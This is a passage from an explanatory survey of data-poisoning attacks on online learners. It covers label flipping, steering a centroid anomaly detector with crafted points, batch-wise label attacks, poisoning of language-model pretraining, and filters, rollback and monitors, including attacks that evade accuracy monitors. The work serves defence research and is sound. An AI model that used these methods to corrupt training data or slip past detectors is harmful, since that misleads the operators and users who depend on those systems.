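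| Learner | None | 40% | All | None, with defence | 40%, with defence | All, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 70.3% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% | 12.3% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% | 42.9% | 29.6% | 54.3% |
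| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 15.3% | 90.6% |

The two single trees had probably learned very little before the attack, which would explain why they seem unaffected when the attacker flips 40% of the labels. Their accuracy, precision and F1 are exactly those of a program that always predicts the majority class, which makes up 94.2% of the examples. If the training data have the same mix, that class still has about 59% of the labels after the attack, so the program's prediction stays the same. The large losses for Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches are better evidence of harm, though 40% is far more than the 1% of messages in the SpamBayes experiment.

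Nwokoye and colleagues highlight the last column, where Streaming Random Patches with the defence reaches 90.6% even though the attacker has flipped every label. This is probably because, with only two classes, flipping a wrong label again makes it right. The extra copies would then have correct labels when the attacker has flipped every label, and wrong ones when there is no attack. This fits the results without an attack, where the defence reduced the accuracy of four of the five learners, in one case from 93.6% to 11.2%. With 40% of labels flipped, the defence improved only Leveraging Bagging.

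The study also ran drift detectors to see whether their alarms coincided with the flipped labels. None did, and the Hoeffding Tree produced 13 alarms both without an attack and with 40% of labels flipped. But no alarm coincided with a flipped label even when the attacker had flipped every training label, and any alarm during training would then have done so. The alarms therefore probably came from data outside the training set. If so, the lack of overlap is little evidence of whether drift detectors can notice poisoning. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work.

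## An anomaly detector that keeps only recent data

Unlike spam and malware filters, which get labels from users or antivirus companies, an anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm at anything too different, so it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. If it keeps learning after installation, it trains on whatever it has accepted, in effect labeling that data "normal". An attacker can therefore corrupt the training data just by sending data that the detector accepts.

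*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker can push one simple detector in this way. According to *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), the problem first arose in the design of virus and intrusion detectors.

### The detector and the attack

The detector converts each item, such as a request to a web server, into a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. It keeps the mean of past points, called the centre, and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius r of that centre. Accepted points update the centre, while rejected points only raise an alarm. The updates are necessary because normal traffic changes, for example with the time of day. The radius stays fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and because attackers could manipulate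 a learned radius as well as the centre.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point A outside the sphere, such as a request that exploits a flaw in the server. The attacker can send new points but can't change old ones. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker always knows where the centre is, since anyone who can watch similar traffic could estimate it.

Each hostile point has to lie inside the sphere, or the detector will discard it. The best position is on the edge of the sphere, directly between the centre and A. The centre then moves slightly towards A, so the next hostile point can lie slightly closer to A. The attack succeeds when the sphere reaches A, so if A starts four radii from the centre, the centre has to move three radii.

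### When all past points count

Suppose the detector starts with n normal points, and every point after that is hostile. In a mean over all points, the kth hostile point has a weight of 1/(n + k). It lies exactly one radius ahead of the current centre, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + k) radii. After i hostile points, the total shift D is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, and these areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). A shift of D therefore requires at least n(e^D − 1) hostile points, which grows exponentially with D. Nelson and Joseph published a result of this kind in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later gave a new proof.

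### When only recent points count

The simplest detector that forgets uses the same update but keeps the weight of each new point at 1/n:

new centre = old centre + (new point − old centre)/n

This is the running price estimate with a learning rate of 1/n. Each hostile point again lies one radius ahead, so each one moves the centre by 1/n, and the total shift is

D = i/n

In the price example, receipts that were too high by a fixed amount could not raise the estimate by more than that amount. Here, the attacker can move the centre any distance by placing each point one radius beyond the centre's latest position.

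The table gives the number of hostile points needed for n = 1,000.

| Shift, in radii | All past points count | Only recent points count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

Forgetting makes a shift of 5 about 29 times cheaper, but it makes hardly any difference to a shift of 0.18.

### Which old point to drop

The update above amounts to removing one copy of the current centre for each new point, a rule called average-out. A detector could instead store its last n points and replace one of them whenever a new point arrives. Kloft and Laskov compare three ways of choosing which point to replace.

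| Rule | What the detector drops | What it stores | Shift after i hostile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Nothing | Centre and a counter | At most ln(1 + i/n) |
| Average-out | A copy of the centre | Centre | i/n |
| Random-out | A random stored point | n points | i/n on average |
| Oldest-out | The oldest stored point | n points | About 2i/n in a long attack |
| Nearest-out | The stored point most like the new one | n points | Proportional to i, at a rate that depends on the data |

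Random-out matches average-out because a randomly chosen point lies, on average, at the centre. A long attack moves an oldest-out detector about twice as fast as an average-out one, although the shift grows linearly under both rules and Kloft and Laskov call them "essentially equivalent". Once hostile points fill the window, the oldest point lies about one radius behind the centre and the new one lies one radius ahead, so each replacement moves the centre by about 2/n radii. For n = 1,000, a shift of 3 radii takes about 1,700 hostile points under oldest-out, compared with 3,000 under average-out.

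Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on a nearest-out detector that stored 100 points, each described by between 2 and 100 numbers, or dimensions. The shift grew linearly, even though a hostile point tends to replace another hostile point under nearest-out, leaving the normal ones in place. With few dimensions, the attack made about as little progress as it did against a detector that keeps everything, but with many dimensions it was faster than against average-out. In high-dimensional data even the nearest stored point is usually far away, so the attacker can place a new point well ahead of the one it replaces.

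### The weakness comes from forgetting

A mean over all past data resists a large shift better than the other detectors, and it is also one of those that need the least memory. Kloft and Laskov note that memory is not the main bottleneck. Storing n points in full does not help, since all three rules that do so allow the shift to grow linearly. A memory constraint matters only indirectly, when a more complicated model has no compact summary like the mean and must discard old data because it can't all be stored.

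The detector discards old data so that it can follow legitimate change. Suppose normal traffic moves by half a radius and the detector still accepts it. With n = 1,000, an average-out detector covers half of that distance after 693 new points, while a mean over 100,000 past points needs another 100,000. By then the mean would include 200,000 points, and an attacker would need 200 times as many hostile points to produce a given shift as when it included only 1,000. Both effects occur because the update treats all accepted points alike. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large n as a compromise, but this slows the response to real change by the same factor as it slows the attack.

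Forgetting old data helps the detector recover after an attack, because accepted normal points undo the shift faster than they would if the detector averaged all its data. However, the attacker may need only one accepted exploit. If the shift exceeds two radii, the detector would reject all the traffic it originally accepted, so it could not recover by itself.

### When the attacker controls only part of the stream

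So far every new point has been hostile, but a working web server also receives normal requests, and these pull the centre back. Suppose each new point is hostile with probability s, and that normal points are centred on the original position. When the centre has moved by D, a hostile point moves it forward by 1/n, and a normal point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change is therefore

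(s − (1 − s)D)/n

This is positive while D is small and reaches zero at D = s/(1 − s). The expected shift starts at zero and approaches this value without passing it, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii if 5% of points are hostile and 0.25 radii if 20% are. In a simulation with s = 5%, n = 100,000 and 500,000 new points, the average shift closely followed the formula.

Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one for a detector that keeps all its data. But the two results make different assumptions about the attacker, and the improvement comes from the normal traffic. With the same share of hostile points, a mean over all data shifts toward the same limit, but more slowly. For s = 5% and n = 1,000, the expected shift reaches 90% of the limit after about 2,400 new points with average-out and about 10,300 with the mean over all data.

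The assumption that normal points stay centred on the original position is strong, because it rules out the distribution shift that made forgetting necessary. If normal traffic moves towards A by itself, the attacker has less distance to cover, and the formula does not account for this.

### Halting on false alarms

The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. As the sphere moves, some normal points fall outside it and no longer pull the centre back, so the attack speeds up. The formula requires more than 75% of points to be hostile for a shift of 3, but a smaller share could be enough because the detector would stop accepting normal points long before the shift reached 3.

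Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule based on false alarms, meaning alarms raised by normal points. If the detector rejects more than a share α of normal points, the operator restores a safe earlier state and temporarily switches off learning. The limit on the expected shift then becomes

(s + α(1 − s)) / ((1 − s)(1 − α))

The rule keeps the limit close to its earlier value when the detector rejects some normal points. With s = 5% and α = 0.5%, the limit is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The proof requires normal points to be spread symmetrically along the line towards A.

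To apply the rule, the operator has to know which alarms are false, and the detector has no labels to show this. In the journal version of the analysis, Kloft and Laskov (2012) suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The cached traffic may itself contain hostile points, so the operator would still need to inspect alarms or keep a trusted set of normal requests. A real change in traffic could also trigger the rule, as with the safeguard for stalled click feeds.

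### Tests on real web traffic

The tests in the journal version drew on 145,069 requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST. Kloft and Laskov used a random sample of 2,950 requests as normal data. For the hostile targets, they used Metasploit, a security-testing tool, to generate 69 attacks based on 20 known exploits. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

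In the first test, the attacker controlled all new traffic. The detector stored 250 requests, used the nearest-out rule and had a radius that gave false alarms on 0.1% of its training data. The attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88, before the detector accepted the exploit. The centre moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, probably because the attacker could only approximate the ideal points. Each hostile point has to be a valid web request, and the researchers built theirs by joining pieces of normal requests, which can make the results conspicuously long.

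They then measured how far each exploit lay outside the sphere of a detector trained on 1,000 requests. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. At these distances, keeping all past data would increase the attacker's work by less than 10%. The large gap between the exponential and linear results therefore matters little for these exploits, much less than the attacker's share of the traffic.

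Setting the limit s/(1 − s) equal to each distance gives the share s that the attacker needs. This share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Simulated attacks on the average-out detector, using the nearest and furthest exploits, agreed with these predictions.

| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
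| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

A false-alarm limit of 0.5% seemed practical in a separate simulation with the WebDAV exploit because it was high enough not to interrupt normal operation. But the normal requests in that simulation were drawn at random from a fixed set of 500, so their distribution never changed. The test supports the formula under its own assumptions but doesn't show how often changes in real traffic would halt the detector.

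Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying 5% to 20% of the traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site. The recorded site had much less traffic, about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker there would need to add roughly 840 requests a day for the nearest exploit and 2,600 for the furthest, which is still fewer than two a minute. The limit therefore gives a small site little protection.

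Timing could also help the attacker, because the proof assumes that hostile points arrive at random among normal ones. On this site, 1% of a day's traffic is about 145 requests. An attacker who spread that many evenly through the day could move the centre by at most about 0.01 radii. Sending them one after another to an average-out detector with n = 1,000 could move it by up to 0.145 radii, enough for five of the 20 exploits. The operator could prevent this by shuffling each day's cached requests before the detector learns from them, though this would delay learning by a day.

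### Neural detectors in industrial plants

The formulas apply to a detector that uses a mean, and later experiments tested whether similar attacks work on neural networks. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors that learn to reproduce the normal sensor readings of an industrial plant and raise an alarm when the error is large. The operator regularly retrains the detector, using only readings that raised no alarm. An attacker who controls a sensor can therefore change its readings gradually until the detector accepts a false value, such as a low water level when the tank is full.

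The detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in a dataset from a water-treatment system. In a follow-up later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reported successful poisoning on both synthetic and real industrial data, so the first result does not show that neural detectors are safe in general. Both studies assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. This makes the detector's resistance in the first study more impressive, but it also means that the successful attacks in the second would be harder to reproduce in a real plant.

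## Labels altered batch by batch: a controlled experiment

In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Riccardo Margiotta, Sebastian Goldt and Guido Sanguinetti study an attacker who changes only the labels and leaves the inputs alone, unlike the attacker in the previous section, who could send new points to the detector but had no labels to change. They begin with an artificial learner simple enough that they can calculate where it ends up, then run similar attacks on image classifiers.

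### Teacher, student and target

A fixed rule called the teacher produces the true labels, and a model called the student learns from them. Each input is a list of random numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The teacher's label is a weighted sum of those numbers. The student also computes a weighted sum, and it learns its weights by gradient descent on one new batch at a time.

The attacker wants the student to learn a different set of weights, the target. The attacker sees each batch before the student does, knows the student's current weights, and replaces every label in the batch as follows:

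altered label = true label + a × (target's label − true label)

The attacker chooses one value of a for the whole batch. With a = 0 the labels stay correct, and with a = 1 they become the target's labels.

The student's relative distance d, which measures the result, is the typical difference between the student's predictions and the true labels, divided by the typical difference between the target's labels and the true ones. A student that has learned the true labels has d = 0, and one that has learned the target has d = 1. In the price example, if the true price is £4 and the attacker wants an estimate of £5, an estimate of £4.50 has d = 0.5.

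For each batch, the attacker incurs a penalty of C × a² for changing labels, where C might represent the risk of detection, plus (1 − d)², the squared distance still to go. The attacker tries to minimise the average total penalty over a long run.

### Large batches and the collapse in accuracy

Very large batches are all alike, so the attacker has no reason to vary a. The student then settles at d = a, as the price estimate does when every receipt is wrong by the same amount. The average cost is Cd² + (1 − d)², which is lowest at

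d = 1/(C + 1)

The student ends up a fifth of the way to the target at C = 4, halfway at C = 1, and four-fifths of the way at C = 0.25. The damage grows smoothly as the penalty on changes falls, and no finite penalty prevents it completely.

Accuracy, by contrast, can drop suddenly. Suppose the sign of the label gives the class, and the target is the teacher with every label flipped. The student's score for each input is then 1 − 2d times the true score. This factor is positive when d is below 0.5, so every predicted class is right, and negative when d is above 0.5, so every one is wrong. Margiotta and colleagues prove that the drop occurs at d = 0.5, which large batches reach when C falls below 1. At C = 1.1 the student still classifies every input correctly, although its scores have shrunk to 5% of their proper size, and at C = 0.9 it classifies every input incorrectly.

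An operator who tracked only accuracy would get no warning, even when testing against correct labels. The shrinking scores would be obvious much earlier. The test-then-train error, measured against the altered labels, would be zero.

The collapse is this abrupt only because the target is the exact opposite of the truth. If the target's weights were at right angles to the teacher's, so that the two agreed on half of all inputs, accuracy would be 76.5% at C = 1.1 and 73.3% at C = 0.9, with no jump in between.

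### Why small batches help the attacker

With small batches, an attacker who looks at each batch before choosing a can do better. Margiotta and colleagues call the step-by-step version of this attack greedy, because it considers only the current batch and its immediate effect on the student. For batches of P examples, the student settles on average at

d = 1/(CP/(P + 2) + 1)

The reason is that some batches are more useful to the attacker than others. Let S be the average squared gap between the target's labels and the true ones in a batch, scaled so that its long-run average is 1. An altered batch pushes the student towards the target in proportion to a × S, but it costs Ca² whatever S is. The best policy is therefore to make large changes when S is large and small ones when it is small:

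a = S(1 − d)/C

(One update barely moves the student, so an attacker who counted only the next prediction would never find a change worth its cost. The attacker has to scale up the immediate benefit, and this rule uses the scale that minimises the long-run cost.)

The student's current predictions correspond to d and the altered labels to a, so a batch moves the student by an amount proportional to (a − d)S. The student settles where this amount averages to zero. For Gaussian inputs, the average of S² is 1 + 2/P, which gives (1 − d)(1 + 2/P)/C = d. Solving for d gives the formula above.

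| Batch size P | d at C = 1 | Average a at C = 1 | Cost C below which accuracy collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.02 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When each batch is a single example, the attacker moves the student three-quarters of the way to the target while shifting the labels by only a quarter of the gap on average. S varies widely from one example to the next, so one change shared by all the labels in a small batch can fit that batch closely. In a large batch, the useful and useless examples average out, so S is always close to 1.

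Most of the benefit of larger batches is reached by a batch size of ten. Going from one example to ten lowers d by 0.2, and going from ten to a million lowers it by less than 0.05. Larger batches don't protect against an attacker who cannot see the data and applies the same a every time, because d = a at any batch size. The same is true of a faulty instrument.

However, batch size stops mattering if the attacker can alter each label separately, as spammers can when they report messages one at a time, because the attacker can then make large changes to the labels of the useful examples and leave the rest almost untouched. With the cost averaged over the batch, the same algebra gives d = 1/(C/3 + 1), or 0.75 at C = 1, for every P. Larger batches therefore help only if the attacker has to change all the labels together, for example by tampering with the calibration of a sensor that supplies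 them.

### Reaching only part of each batch

So far the attacker has controlled every label. Suppose instead that the attacker can alter a random share ρ of each large batch, by a common amount, and pays only for those labels. The correct labels pull the student back, so it settles at d = ρa, and the cheapest attack gives

d = 1/(C/ρ + 1)

At C = 1, an attacker who can change half the labels reaches d = 0.33, and one who can change a tenth reaches 0.09. When the penalty on changes is small, the formula places labels beyond the target. For example, with C = 0.1 and ρ = 10%, the attacker would reach d = 0.5 by shifting each accessible label by five times its distance to the target. If labels cannot go past the target, d cannot exceed ρ.

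In this linear model, an attacker who flips labels at random must flip half of them to reach d = 0.5. Flipping the labels with the largest true values reaches the same point with only about 12%, because those examples produce the largest updates. These flips are also the easiest to notice, since each flipped label is far from what an undamaged model would predict.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, tested an attack that chooses which labels to flip, using classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. In each round, the attacker can see a share k of the examples and flip the labels of a share b of those. For each example they can see, the attacker calculates how far the most harmful wrong label would turn the model's update away from the direction it would take with the correct labels, then flips the labels with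 the largest effect. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for a single round when the learner averages its gradients and the model is a logistic regression.

Flipping chosen labels generally reduced accuracy more than flipping the same number at random, and altering 5% of the labels was enough to do damage. For a fixed total share of flipped labels, k × b, the attacker often did more damage by seeing more of the batch than by flipping a larger part of what it saw. The same is true of the linear student. The table gives d when the attacker flips 5% of all labels in large batches, always choosing the labels with the largest true values among those it can access.

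| Share of labels within reach | Share of those flipped | d |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.28 |

An attacker who can flip 5% of the labels in a batch therefore does over five times as much damage by choosing which ones to flip from the whole batch as by flipping a random 5%. This supports Bursztein's advice to limit how much of the training data a small group can supply.

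However, the models trained for 200 epochs, so the experiments were not a pure test of streaming. The attacker could choose new flips many times as the model changed, whereas a single pass allows only one choice for each example.

### Digits, photographs and knowledge of the future

Margiotta and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on real images of handwritten digits and photographs. Some of the classifiers were neural networks, for which the formulas no longer hold exactly, but the general pattern remained. Greedy attacks were very efficient, especially when the data arrived in small batches.

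Greedy attacks were nearly as effective as attacks that knew the whole future stream. The linear case suggests that this is because, at a small learning rate, the student averages over many batches, so no single future batch matters much. The attacker needs to know only roughly how useful future batches will be on average, and can estimate this from past batches if the data do not drift. Knowing the future should help more at a high learning rate or when the data are about to change.

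Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows all 400 examples in the stream and their order from the start, and can alter a limited number of them. It can change both labels and inputs, as long as every number in an input stays between −1 and 1. For two classes and a linear model, reversing the sign of every number in an input has the same effect on the update as flipping its label, so the attacker keeps the labels fixed and searches only over inputs. To find the most damaging changes, it tracks how each one affects all the later updates.

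Which examples are best to alter depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker cares only about the final model, and the learning rate is constant or falls slowly, most of the altered examples are near the end of the stream. The price example works the same way because a constant r gives the latest receipts the most weight. If the attacker wants errors throughout the run, the altered examples are nearer the start or spread out. One successful strategy used part of the budget to teach the model a wrong rule at the start, then altered examples at regular intervals to maintain it.

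When the learning rate falls quickly, the early examples are the best ones to attack in both cases, and the attacks do more damage than under the other schedules. For example, if a price estimate uses r = 0.25/n for the nth receipt, the first receipt still has a weight of about 6% after 400 receipts, nearly 100 times the weight of the last. As with the long-established coefficients in Google's click model, wrong labels have little effect if they arrive late, but the effect of early ones fades slowly.

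The attacks that took account of the order of the data outperformed one designed for offline training. They also outperformed simple label flips, but that comparison shows the weakness of badly chosen flips more than of label attacks in general, so it need not contradict the later results on labels. The simple attacker flipped labels at the start of the stream, at the end or at random, without calculating which flips would do the most harm, and could not adjust the inputs.

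These results also do not measure how much an attacker gains from knowing future examples, because the weaker attackers differed in other ways too. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard address that question in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), where the attacker sees the current example but neither the later ones nor the distribution they come from. They treat the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker steers the model's parameters by changing the data.

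One of their methods, model predictive control, plans several changes ahead using a guess about future data, makes only the first change, and plans again when the next example arrives. Another uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy by trial and error. They also derive a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the real sequence, and the attacks in their experiments were nearly optimal. Given these results and the greedy ones, keeping future data secret is a weak defence when the stream is stable.

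### A fixed truth and an attacker who sees the model

The teacher in *Attacks on Online Learners* never changes, so the experiment leaves out drift, the usual reason for learning online. Drift would make the attack harder to recognise, because labels all shifted by the same amount *a* look exactly like a real change in the rule.

Drift also gives operators a reason to use higher learning rates. In the large-batch case, the learning rate affects how soon the student reaches its final position, but not what that position is. Under a constant attack, a student that follows the price rule covers 90% of the distance to its final position in 22 batches at a rate of 0.1, and in 230 batches at 0.01. The long-run value of d can therefore greatly overstate the effect of a short attack on a slow learner.

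The analysis also includes no defence, so the student accepts every label. The cost C represents whatever might discourage the attacker. An operator cannot easily measure C for a real system, so the formulas are better for comparing designs than for predicting damage. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's flips remained harmful when the learner replaced the average gradient with a median, or with an average that excluded extreme values. Their attack also stayed within typical limits on the size of an update.

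It is a strong assumption that the attacker knows the student's weights, especially when a company keeps its model private. An attacker without the weights might instead train a similar model on whatever data are accessible and choose changes that harm the copy. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi discuss this as a more realistic case, but their main experiments give the attacker full access.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) keep the assumption for a different purpose in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They calculate an upper limit on the damage any attacker can do, including one who watches every update, and such a limit should not depend on what the attacker knows. In their setting, each example is hostile with a fixed probability, and the attacker can choose its value only from a bounded set.

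The method assigns a score to every state of the model. Suppose the current loss plus the expected change in score is at most B, for every state and every action the attacker can take. Over a long run, the changes in score add up to the final score minus the initial score, which becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps. The long-run average loss is therefore at most B.

In the price example, suppose each receipt has a 5% chance of being false, by at most £1. Let the loss be the amount by which the estimate is too high, and let the score be the loss divided by r. On average, one update changes the score by 5% of the false receipt's error, minus the current loss. Adding the loss leaves 5% of the error, which is at most 5p, so B is 5p. Even an attacker who studies the estimate before every false receipt cannot raise it by more than 5p on average.

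The calculation is harder for classifiers, and Bose and colleagues carried it out only for linear ones. They tested pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the data corrupted. The attacks they tried always did less damage than the calculated limit, so the damage from the worst possible attack lies between what they observed and that limit. The limit depended strongly on the learning rate and on how heavily the learner penalised large weights. They chose these settings using other pairs of classes, as an operator could do before the stream begins. Extending the limits to deep networks remains future work.

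The damage from a small share of bad data may also grow differently in large networks. In the linear model with partial access, d is roughly proportional to ρ when ρ is small, so the squared error grows roughly as ρ². Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that quadratic growth of this kind is typical whenever the training loss varies smoothly around a well-defined best model. But when they trained language models on partly corrupted text, without an adaptive attacker, the damage grew as a non-integer power of the corrupted share, and that power changed with the model's size and during training.

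The proposed explanation is that rare examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples loses some of that information, but allowing them more influence lets in more of the corruption. In the solvable model, this trade-off makes the damage scale with the corrupted share raised to a power below 2. For one distribution of rare examples (a tail exponent of 4), the power is 1.5 when data are plentiful and about 0.67 when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Cutting the corrupted share by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage 10,000-fold under the square law, 1,000-fold with a power of 1.5, and only about 22-fold with a power of 0.67.

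## Filters and monitors tested on poisoned streams

The learners in the previous section accepted every label. A program can instead reject a batch, reduce its effect, delay it or undo the update later. It has to decide with little information, because the data that might expose a bad batch have not arrived yet.

### Five defences and their costs

| Defence | What the program does | What it stores | How it slows adaptation |
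|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Rejects inputs above a set size, or shortens large gradients (gradient clipping) | One number | A large genuine correction takes several updates |
| Outlier filter | Rejects examples unlike those it treats as normal | Class averages, or thousands of examples | It rejects genuine examples of a new kind |
| Trusted-data check | Tries the update on a copy of the model and rejects it if the loss on trusted examples rises | The trusted examples and the copy | It rejects good updates once the trusted examples are out of date |
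| Delay | Holds each batch until people or later data can expose a fault | Every waiting batch | The model is always out of date by the length of the delay |
| Rollback | Restores a saved model after a fault | One or more saved models | The model loses everything it has learned since |

The 50p cap in the price example is a size limit that someone has to choose, and a good value may not be known in advance. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that sets the limit from the stream itself. The operator states the largest number of outliers to expect, k, and the filter stores the k + 1 largest gradient sizes so far. It skips any example whose gradient is more than twice the smallest size on the list. At most k of the listed sizes can come from outliers, so at least one is genuine, and no gradient more than twice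 the largest genuine one can reach the model.

With k = 1,000, the list takes only 4 KB. But if all gradients have been about the same size and a real change in the data makes them ten times larger, the filter skips the next 1,000 examples before its list reflects the change.

Filtering extreme gradients also keeps them from lowering the learning rate too much. Some methods, including the one Google has used to predict ad clicks, lower the rate as the sum of squared gradients grows. One gradient 100 times the usual size adds as much to that sum as 10,000 ordinary ones, so the model learns more slowly long after the outlier has passed.

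A trusted-data check takes little memory on a server but a lot of computation. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as making a prediction, so testing 1,000 trusted examples after every batch of 100 would take over three times as much as training on the batch. Like the test for SpamBayes, the check can miss damage that does not affect predictions on the trusted examples.

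Another way to limit brief attacks is to restrict the influence of any one period. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) does this by combining the predictions of several models. Suppose nine models each train on a different month and vote. Poisoning that lasted two months can change at most two votes, so a result of seven to two is safe. After a real change, however, most of the models won't have trained on the new data until five months have passed. Bose and colleagues point out that the attacker in this analysis corrupts a stored dataset all at once and can't react to the model as it learns.

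Rollback works only if a saved copy predates the attack. Suppose an operator saves the model every 100 updates and keeps the latest five copies. If an attack goes unnoticed for 1,000 updates, all five are damaged. Keeping copies about 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 updates old would use the same memory and include one from before the attack.

### Four filters against two kinds of attacker

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studied how well filters protect a logistic regression that learns from one example at a time. It considered two attackers who both know the model and the filter's rules. The "semi-online" attacker knows the whole clean stream, can insert a limited number of examples anywhere, and wants the final model to match a chosen target. The "fully online" attacker knows only the stream so far, can insert examples only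 at fixed positions, and wants the model to make errors on clean examples throughout.

The table shows what they proved about the semi-online attacker.

| Filter | What it accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Any input up to a set size | The attacker always succeeds quickly |
| Trusted labelling | Inputs from anyone, with labels from a trusted source | Depends on whether correctly labelled inputs can move the model towards the target |
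| Distance to centre | Examples close to the average of their class | Fails at loose settings, can block the attack at strict ones |
| Slab | Examples close to that average along the line joining the two class averages | The same, but in the experiments it worked at looser settings |

The size limit is weak because each inserted example can remove a fixed share of the remaining distance to the target. If 50 examples leave 10% of the distance, 100 leave 1%. When the limit is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of examples the attacker needs, but the lower limit also rejects more clean examples.

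The Slab filter can do better because it restricts the direction of the updates. Suppose the class averages lie 2 units on either side of zero, and the filter accepts examples within 1.5 units of their own class average. Accepted positive examples then lie between 0.5 and 3.5, and accepted negative ones between −3.5 and −0.5. Each accepted example moves the model in the right direction along the line, so the attacker can't reverse the model however many are added. If the filter instead accepts examples within 2.5 units, some positive examples can lie below zero, and the attacker can succeed quickly.

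The experiments used medical records of breast tumours (9 features), film reviews (100 features) and two sets of small pictures (784 features each). The semi-online attacker could insert 80 examples into the tumour data, 100 into each set of pictures and 200 into the reviews. Of the three filters tested, the size limit was the weakest and Slab was potentially the strongest, because it could block every attack tried while accepting 70% to 80% of the clean examples. For the pictures, the two class averages take up only about 6 KB. Wang and colleagues did not test trusted labelling because they had no suitable source of labels.

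In these tests, the attacker tried to turn the model into the exact reverse of the clean one, which is the kind of change Slab guards against. The results are much weaker evidence about an attacker who wants the model to misclassify one particular message.

### When clean examples undo the damage

The fully online attacker supplied 10% of the examples in streams of 400 or 1,000. Slab was again the most effective filter on all four datasets. The attacks did the least damage on the tumour data and the most on the film reviews, where a model with a weak filter could make more errors than there were inserted examples. Most of the best settings accepted 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because stricter filters slowed learning and looser ones let in too much poison.

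Two artificial problems help explain why the datasets differed so much. In both, the attacker adds one example for every ten clean ones, and the filter limits inputs to a size of 1. In the first, the input is a single number, 1 or −1, and the label is its sign, so any clean example is enough to learn the whole rule from. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples.

The other problem has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains only one of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. At first, a clean example corrects one coefficient by about 0.5, while an inserted example can move all 10,000 coefficients the wrong way by about 0.005 each. About 1,000 inserted examples arrive between two clean examples of the same feature, enough to undo ten such corrections.

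In either problem, a size limit slightly below 1 would reject every clean example, so the model would train only on the attacker's examples. Bose and colleagues suggest choosing a learner's settings to minimise its normal loss plus a multiple of the worst loss an attacker could cause.

The study does not test drift. It sets the class averages for Slab and the distance filter from clean data that the attacker can't alter, and then keeps them fixed. If genuine positive examples in the earlier illustration moved from 2 to 4, a Slab filter that accepts only examples within 1.5 units of the old average would reject most of them. Updating the averages from accepted data would help but would also give the attacker a way to move the filter, as with the anomaly detector.

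### Damage that appears later

A monitor that stops training when accuracy falls can help only if the damage is visible in time. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, showed that an attacker can make a model fragile while its accuracy stays almost normal, so a single later update does most of the damage. In one test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was still 82.09% after 1,000 manipulated updates, but one more update cut it to 27.66%. The batch used for that last update was clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack. By comparison, an ordinary poisoned batch cut accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

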